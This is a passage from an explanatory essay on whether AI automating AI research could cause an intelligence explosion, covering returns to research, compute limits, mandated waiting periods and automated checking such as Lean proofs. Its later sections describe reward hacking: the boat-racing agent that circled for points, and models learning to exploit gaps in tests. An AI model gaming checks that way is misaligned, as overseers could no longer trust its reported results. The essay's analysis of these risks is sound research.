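The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

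As long as people do the research, R depends on how many of them the lab employs, and growth slows down unless it keeps hiring. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R becomes proportional to A, because doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research the chips can do. Leaving out the constant, this gives

(dA/dt)/A = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

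The ratio is also roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.25, efficiency doubles 1.25 times, which more than doubles the lab's research capacity, so the next doubling of total research comes sooner. If r is 0.8, capacity less than doubles, and the next doubling takes longer.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months. The equation then implies that each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. That is about 0.87 times as long if β is 0.8, and about 1.19 times if β is 1.25.

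| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.1 months |
| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 14.3 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take just under three years if r is 1.25 and more than twelve years if it is 0.8, although the two labs would look much the same after the first year. With r at 1.25, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months, the same sort of infinity that appeared in Solomonoff's calculation, though a real lab would reach some limit first.

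### What r might be

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. If r were that low for AI research, the feedback loop would fade quickly.

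Software seems to give better returns. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain from each new version. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings in computing time, and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, reports an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above it. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were all above 1. But each of these estimates uses a single average growth rate and measures effort by the number of people publishing papers, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

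Research effort is hard to measure everywhere. For example, language models rely on a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill suspect that counting academic work properly would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise r.

The figures for the whole economy have a more basic weakness, because research effort and productivity rose so steadily together that Erdil and colleagues could not estimate λ and β separately. For that purpose, 67 years of data were about as informative as three independent observations. They could not even reject the hypothesis that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

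The Forethought estimates try to work out what r would be for AI research specifically. An earlier paper by Eth and Davidson argued that r could be high enough for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate of about 1.4 and then adjust it five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and not just cheaper.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining.
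- They cut it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer be growing.
- They cut it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines on which nobody had yet tried the easy ideas.
- They cut it to 1.2, because returns probably get worse as software approaches its limits.

Davidson and Houlden's final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would at first keep speeding up at about 60%. That 60% follows almost entirely from their decision to spread the estimate by a factor of three on either side of 1.2. The 1.2 itself depends heavily on their adjustments. Without the doubling for capability, which they base on small experiments and studies of human productivity, it would be about 0.6. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

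Ho and Whitfill make a much larger correction for compute than Davidson and Houlden do. Using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025, they estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the effective input to research. If compute stops growing while AI labour increases, r falls by a factor of three, which puts all their estimates of r below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for experiment compute, although their next reduction, for machines that stop getting bigger, deals with a related problem.

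Tadepalli has more recent estimates, from a model in which an explosion requires returns on both capability and efficiency to be above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and both were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute that labs need for training and experiments, so the 49% does not account for a compute shortage.

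Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do part of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents arrived, so the loop cannot yet sustain itself, but they think the figure has been rising. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which can be far off.

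All these estimates are close enough to 1, and uncertain enough, that r could easily be above or below it. This makes it hard to justify confidently predicting or dismissing an explosion.

### One jump, steady growth or runaway growth

The labs could see a dramatic acceleration even if r is below 1, because handing research over to AI would increase the amount of research. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company would do 900 times as much thinking, but they expect its software to improve only about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, because the AI systems would partly duplicate each other's work and would still have to share the same chips for experiments.

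If r is below 1, this is a one-off speed-up, and the pace then falls, though perhaps not quickly. In the invented example with r at 0.8, an eightfold speed-up would wear off after 12 doublings of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra researchers add less than they do in that example, which weakens the feedback whether the pace is rising or falling. With their median figures and r still at 0.8, the speed-up would take about 40 doublings to wear off.

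Progress could also settle at a steady, faster rate. On fixed compute this happens only if r is exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But labs keep buying chips, and new chips can make up for ideas getting harder. If r is below 1 and the compute for AI researchers grows at a constant rate, the equation above gives a steady growth rate for efficiency of

r/(1−r) × the growth rate of compute

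With r at 0.8, efficiency grows four times as fast as compute. Without the loop, a lab that expanded its human staff at the same rate as compute would see efficiency grow only 0.8 times as fast as compute. A loop too weak to cause runaway growth could therefore still make software improve five times as fast, as long as compute kept growing.

Each doubling comes sooner than the last only if r is above 1. Even then, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, growth would not quite follow the equation, which treats improvement as continuous. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because a better model has to be finished before it can help build the next. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and finite gains in each cannot make efficiency infinite. Efficiency can still grow faster than any exponential, but the paper predicts that such a period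 would end when the rounds cannot get any shorter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one round does not necessarily shorten the next, and that checking improvements may require more resources over time.

People who argue about an "intelligence explosion" do not always mean the same thing by it. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses it for any dramatic acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less, which a large one-off speed-up could achieve. Davidson and Houlden's main results are about this weaker kind. They estimate that, once AI does all the research, there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting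 in more than ten.

Amodei's forecast does not need runaway growth either. If powerful AI was only a few years away at the old pace, a temporary speed-up would be enough to bring it forward. So his forecast could be right even if r is below 1, and a few generations of models in quick succession would not show that r is above 1.

Patel's forecast is more ambitious. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Soon after that, he expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which came out about six years apart. Davidson and Houlden's model makes that pace plausible, with a chance of between 20% and 60% once AI has taken over all the research. Patel's timing is more doubtful, because the model's estimate applies only after full automation, and even Clark, who works at one of the companies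 trying to achieve it, leaves up to a 40% chance that it will not have happened by the end of 2028.

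## Limits inside the lab: computing power, training time and human review

How much chips and training time will hold back Amodei's loop depends on their share of the whole development cycle. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, shows why. If a share p of some work runs s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole runs S times faster, where

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

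If 80% of a 100-day project runs ten times faster, that part takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the whole project runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the fast part took no time, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never run more than five times faster.

The table applies the law to an imaginary lab that takes 90 days to get from one model to the next. The numbers are invented.

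| Step | Days without AI | Coding 10 times faster | Coding, review and decisions 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Running experiments | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewing code, choosing what to try, judging results | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Final training run | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 54 | 45 |
| Speed-up | | 1.7 times | 2 times |

This lab spends almost all of the last 45 days waiting for its chips to finish computing. However good the models became at coding and making decisions, it could not get below 40 days without shortening its experiments or the training run.

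Real labs can speed up more than this, because they can overlap the steps and change the mix of work when one part needs far fewer resources. How much more depends on which step is slowing them down.

### Code review

In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, and in that quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. As a result, Anthropic reports, human code review has become "a new bottleneck". An engineer who used to spend 45 minutes a day reading colleagues' code would need six hours to read eight times as much. Staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

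Anthropic now also has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When the company tested this automated reviewer on its past code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a good result, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but two thirds would still have got through. A model may also miss the same kinds of mistakes when it reviews code as when it writes it.

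Code review is an unusual limit because a lab can remove it at any time by accepting code that nobody has read. It slows development only as long as the lab wants people to understand what they are running.

There is also some evidence that work other than coding limits researchers less strictly than Amdahl's law implies. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, even infinitely fast coding could at most double code output, because researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code output. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, but correcting for this with Kwa's rough estimate still leaves a 4.4-fold increase.

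This argument fails if much of the new code is barely useful, which Kwa finds somewhat plausible. He describes colleagues generating things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page showing the dependencies between a project's tasks. He estimates that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but notes that others at METR disagree.

Tadepalli derives a more general ceiling that allows for this flexibility. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited compute, research can run at most

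1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times as fast as it would with people alone. Here σ (sigma) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. If AI can do 80% of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is five, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, it is 25, and as σ approaches 1 the ceiling disappears. The tasks left to people could therefore be a severe limit or a fairly mild one, even if the share that AI can do is the same.

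### Experiments and training runs

No lab has unlimited compute. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. All three can draw on the same chips, so a lab that runs more AI researchers may have less compute left to test their ideas.

Labs are already shifting compute from serving users to research, as Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed in an interview with Patel (no relation). But the compute used to serve customers is limited. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper that models the effects of slowing AI down, has a scenario in which half of a lab's compute already goes to research on capabilities and 5% to safety. Such a lab could not quite double the compute it uses for capability research even if it stopped serving customers. Doubling the compute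 would not double the speed of research either. In one of the paper's examples, it takes four times the compute to make research twice as fast.

The final training run causes a different kind of delay, because a lab cannot fully test a large model before training it. But the length of the run is partly the lab's choice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of roughly two to six per year, so a lab could match last year's model on the same chips in a half to a sixth of the time. Labs have preferred to train better models, and the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold per year. A lab in a hurry could instead train smaller models more often.

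*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes could hold back progress. An older talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, considers the need to retrain models from scratch and the cost of experiments, and concludes that neither would be decisive.

Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled a delay of this kind. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median result in which dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the lab continues its research during the delay,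 so the eventual training run can use better methods. If the model is roughly right, training time matters much less than the 20 days in the table suggest.

### Chips and electricity

Most of these limits would ease if labs could keep buying more chips. Kwa puts the growth of compute at about three times per year. To work out what that is worth, he uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to

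(labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Tripling compute would then make research about 1.6 times as fast, even if researchers became no more productive. If compute stayed fixed, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research.

This growth depends on factories and power lines that AI researchers cannot build from inside a data centre. Anthropic says that chip manufacturing or electricity grid expansion could be the binding constraint on AI, although it considers a stall unlikely. A lab can increase its computing power faster than the total supply grows by outbidding others, but this gets harder as its share of the supply rises. Dylan Patel expects two labs to control most of the world's computing power soon.

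Slower growth in compute could slow AI progress in two ways. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that a model's abilities depend on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need compute. If compute grew half as fast, training runs would grow more slowly, and algorithmic progress would eventually fall to half its former rate. The second assumption is extreme because it gives researchers no role apart from the chips they use, so the result is best read as an upper limit on how much a chip shortage could matter.

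So far, no shortage has stopped progress from speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

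Anthropic may also have avoided a compute bottleneck by buying more compute. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers made more productive by AI get more out of each extra chip, which gives the company a strong reason to expand its research compute at the same time. Once he allows for that expansion, AI's share falls below half. If he is right, a lab whose supply of chips stopped growing would see considerably less acceleration than Anthropic has.

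### Can more researchers replace chips?

Tadepalli's argument relies on the assumption that AI research needs both researchers and compute. Researchers come up with the experiments worth running, but they need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Even so, a lab may still be able to make up for having less of one by using more of the other.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, here between research labour and compute. When σ is 0, extra labour is useless without more compute, just as extra drivers are useless without more taxis. When σ is above 1, enough of one can replace the other. In Greenblatt's formula, σ is exactly 1. Ten times the labour on the same chips makes research about 3.5 times as fast, and each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies the speed by about 3.5 again, so research speed has no ceiling.

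*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that period. The more easily a lab can use chips in place of people, the more its compute per researcher should have risen in response.

They found that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee (σ = 2.58). This suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes, and that enough AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

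They then changed one assumption, counting how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models instead of counting compute. Those models had grown so much that each experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. On this reading, labs bought more compute per researcher because every experiment needed more of it. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

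The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. The researcher who removed near-copies of web pages, for example, compared two small models. If her test still gives the right answer when the lab's best model is a hundred times larger, the lab can run more tests as its compute grows. If the test also has to be a hundred times larger, a lab with a hundred times the compute can run only as many tests as before.

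This difference decides whether software alone could produce runaway growth. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether r, the returns to research, is also above 1. If σ is below 1, research on a fixed stock of chips eventually reaches a maximum speed, however many AI researchers the lab has. Runaway growth would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers could have set it off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

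Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right, and their data cannot settle it. In favour of the version with large experiments, they note that if compute alone were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. But the data for that version are worse. They had only 27 observations and no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. The estimate of 2.58 is not very secure either, since it fell to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

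### Getting more from the same chips

The usual reply to worries about compute is that AI researchers would use it better, for example by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, the lab can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change whether growth runs away. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small experiments, so that the experiments could keep shrinking relative to the largest models.

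Small experiments cannot test some ideas because they pay off only at large scale. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss examples such as the transformer and the "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each input. A lab that relied on small tests might have rejected both. AI researchers with small experiment budgets could therefore make rapid progress on minor improvements while missing the most important ideas.

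Choosing experiments better partly avoids this problem. If a lab could tell in advance which nine of its ten planned experiments would fail, it would need only a tenth of the compute. Even without this foresight, AI researchers could check every program for mistakes before running it on expensive chips, or stop a hopeless run early. These savings depend on research judgment, in which Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people.

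Efficiency gains could also free compute. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, which is small but shows that AI can already contribute. Larger gains would let a lab run more experiments on models of a given ability, but not more experiments at the frontier if it also used the gains to push the frontier forward. For example, if new algorithms made every chip twice as effective, the lab could double the effective compute used to train its best model, but experiments close to that model's size would also need twice as much, so it could run only as many of them as before.

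So these replies are strongest if labs can learn most of what they need from small models. Small models may be enough for research on data filtering but not for research on new model designs. If so, σ has no single value and depends on the kind of progress a lab is pursuing.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026, two forecasters discussed how far a fixed supply of compute could take AI. For *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*. Patel asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%.

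Erdil said that their main difference was over the "software-only singularity", a loop that continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement without more compute or real-world data. It might, for instance, fit ten years of progress into six months. He said the evidence was too weak to give this a high probability, and he put it at 10–20% over the next three years.

Kokotajlo thought the labs were already close to fully automating AI research. He considered it slightly more likely than not that they would do so in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 as the next possibilities. He expected progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he was less sure of this. He thought current weaknesses, such as the large amount of data models need to learn, would then "melt away relatively quickly" because so much research would go into fixing them.

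Both forecasts combine the chance that AI takes over the research in time with the chance that a large acceleration follows. Clark puts the first at 60% or more by the end of 2028. Davidson and Houlden put the second at about 20%, defining a large acceleration as more than ten years of progress in one year. Multiplying 60% by 20% gives 12%, which is within Erdil's range. If three years of progress in one year is enough, the second figure rises to 60% and the result to 36%. Kokotajlo must therefore be more confident than these authors that AI will take over the research in time, that a large acceleration will follow, or that a smaller acceleration would be enough.

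Whitfill and Wu's data could settle little, so Erdil's caution seems justified. The same data would not justify confidence that a shortage of compute will stop the loop, and Erdil did not claim any. His median date for full automation is 2040, earlier than the date of around 2045 he once gave Patel for AI that can do everything a remote worker can. The two men agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart and that society needs a plan in either case.

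### Waiting on purpose

Labs could also slow the loop deliberately. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI research by AI. He wants to allow everyday uses, such as having a model write code that filters data, while preventing full recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

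Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that limits the chain reaction.

How much a 60-day wait delays a lab depends on what the lab does in the meantime. If all research stopped, the wait would stretch a 90-day development cycle to 150 days. But the rule applies only to the new model, so the lab can keep using the previous one. If research goes 80% as fast with the previous model, the lab does 48 days' worth of work during the wait and loses only 12 days.

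| Wait | Cycle if research stops | Cycle if the old model is 80% as fast | Cycle if the old model is 50% as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| 14 days | 104 days | 93 days | 97 days |
| 60 days | 150 days | 102 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 180 days | 108 days | 135 days |

The control rod comparison is therefore partly right. A wait has little effect when each model is only slightly better than the last, but the effect grows with the size of the improvement. Training runs and experiments already under way would not slow down because an older model was running them, so the real losses could be smaller than the table shows.

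Estimates from the AI Futures Project's model support the same conclusion. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. All of these delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped in September to gain from pacing.

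annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that the waiting period before internal deployment start when a company files a fingerprint of a model version with an auditor. The company could keep training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. Compute also keeps growing while a lab waits. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that started a year late could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the difference for safety or to catch up.

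The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day commitment is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He calls this optimistic, because six generations may be far too many and he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If the older model worked 80% as fast, as in the table, the total delay would be only 17 days.

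The same calculation gives a more favorable result for Amodei's proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, roughly the low end of the year or two he hoped for, but only if research stops during each wait. If research continues at 80% of its usual speed with the older model, the time lost is only 10 to 15 weeks.

Häggström's main objection is moral. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do, and he wants Anthropic to stop. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would mainly put another company in the lead, but it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

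## Why easily checked tasks advance first

A shortage of chips would slow every kind of AI research, but Hassabis's doubts at Davos were mainly about work whose results people cannot verify quickly. If he is right, how far AI research can accelerate itself depends on how much of it a computer can check.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Many solutions take far longer to find than to check. Most people would have to try one candidate after another to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they could confirm that 89 and 97 work with one multiplication.

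The Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since 1939, shows the same gap on a larger scale. It concerns polynomial maps, which move every point in space to another point using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if a certain measure of how the map stretches space has the same non-zero value everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. A single map that passes the stretching test but sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture. Nobody found one for 87 years, until an AI model did on 19 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

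Hassabis called the areas that are hard to check "NP-hard domains", a loose use of a term from computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but solutions to many NP-hard problems are still easy to check. For example, finding a delivery route through 1,000 towns that is shorter than a given length is NP-hard, but a computer can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. Nobody knows a quick way to check, in general, that no shorter route exists. Hassabis was talking about "messiness" and answers that are "not so easy to verify", so he probably meant domains without a quick check.

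No one knows whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. This is the P versus NP question, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles in NP grows exponentially with their size. Solving them is therefore easier than most experts believed, but it could still be much harder than checking a solution.

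### Training on automatic checks

Labs can use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks whose results are easy to check. To make a model better at programming, for example, a lab collects thousands of programming problems, each with tests that a correct program should pass. The model attempts each problem many times, a computer runs the tests on every attempt, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed.

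One common method compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 2 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.125. Each pass is then 0.875 above the average and each failure 0.125 below it. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these differences, strongly towards each pass and slightly away from each failure. Nobody has to know what the successful programs did right.

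If all 16 attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Checking therefore doesn't help with problems the model never solves, and a task can be easy to check without being easy for AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best models for failing to multiply numbers consistently, although a pocket calculator could have checked their answers.

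The faster a lab can check a model's attempts, the rarer the successes it can look for. A model that solves a problem once in every 100 attempts has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500. If testing each attempt takes a second, a computer can check all 500 in under nine minutes. An expert who needs an hour for each would take about three months of full-time work, and attempts that need a laboratory experiment could take even longer to check.

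### Good checks and bad ones

Automatic checks vary a lot in quality. The best is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the checker works properly and the theorem is stated correctly, a wrong proof cannot pass.

A suite of software tests is a weaker check because it tries a program on only some of the possible inputs. A program meant to sort any list could pass three tests by storing their answers. Good suites make this kind of cheating difficult, and such tests have been good enough to measure rapid progress. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report, and its fix has to pass the project's own tests. Anthropic reports that models went from solving a few per cent of these problems to nearly all of them in two years.

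A benchmark score combines the results of many easily checked tasks or exam questions into one number. Some questions are flawed, with no correct answer or more than one, so scores often level off below 100%. A benchmark is also only a sample of tasks, so a model that does well on it may do worse on similar work outside it.

The weakest of these checks is another model's judgement. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to judge whether Claude has completed coding sessions successfully. In a related test, Claude compared the next steps that a model and a researcher had chosen in a project, and Anthropic checked whether it favoured the model's. In 127 cases where the researcher's step had been good, Claude rated the model's step higher only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore did not simply favour models, but it could still have missed the same errors they do.

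Grading by a model is also the only one of these checks that can be used on almost any written work. A proof checker can't determine whether a research plan is sensible. As work gets less like mathematics, labs have to rely on worse checks.

This makes Hassabis's claim hard to test, because nobody can measure progress on a task without some way to score it. Easily checked tasks might seem to advance first partly because they have benchmarks. Anthropic's figures for open-ended coding are some evidence of this. On the problems with the least clear specifications, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Those results come from the Claude judge, so they are less reliable than SWE-bench scores, but they suggest that models are improving quickly at work that has no ready-made test.

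A weak check can also steer training in the wrong direction. In 2016 Jack Clark and Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, so the system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the system scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

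A lab that makes many attempts at a hard problem has this difficulty even if its model is not looking for loopholes. Suppose the check passes every correct answer and a small share of wrong ones. The table shows the share of passing answers that are correct.

| | Check passes 10% of wrong answers | Check passes 1% of wrong answers | Check passes 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right in 10% of attempts | 53% | 92% | 99% |
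| Model is right in 1% of attempts | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Model is right in 0.1% of attempts | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Harder problems need more reliable checks. A test suite that passes one in every hundred wrong programs is fine for routine work, but at the limit of a model's ability, where few of its programs are correct, most of those that pass could be wrong. Training makes this worse because it rewards wrong programs that pass as much as correct ones, so the model will mostly learn to exploit the gaps in the tests if that is easier than learning to solve the problem.

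### Proofs that a computer can check

By this reasoning, AI should do especially well in mathematics, where the check is close to perfect. The proof checker most mathematicians use is Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A mathematician or a model writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks the proofs. New work builds on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean's users have written and checked.

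The most famous result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after months of work with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages would take almost seven years at 100 pages a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release.

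They followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. The first is whether the theorem in the code is the one people mean. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it does not exclude zero. That error is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement, but an error that made a theorem too easy would let a worthless proof pass the check. In this case, Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined carefully.

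Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that dozens of people reported that it did. His third question is whether the code proves that statement, since somebody could hide a changed definition or an extra assumption among millions of lines. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.

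The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean, which has had at least one serious bug of this kind. The communities therefore exported the proof as raw data and ran it through several other checkers, two of which have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) reports that the file was 61.6 gigabytes and that one checker took 27 minutes 42 seconds to process it and another took 3 minutes 15 seconds.

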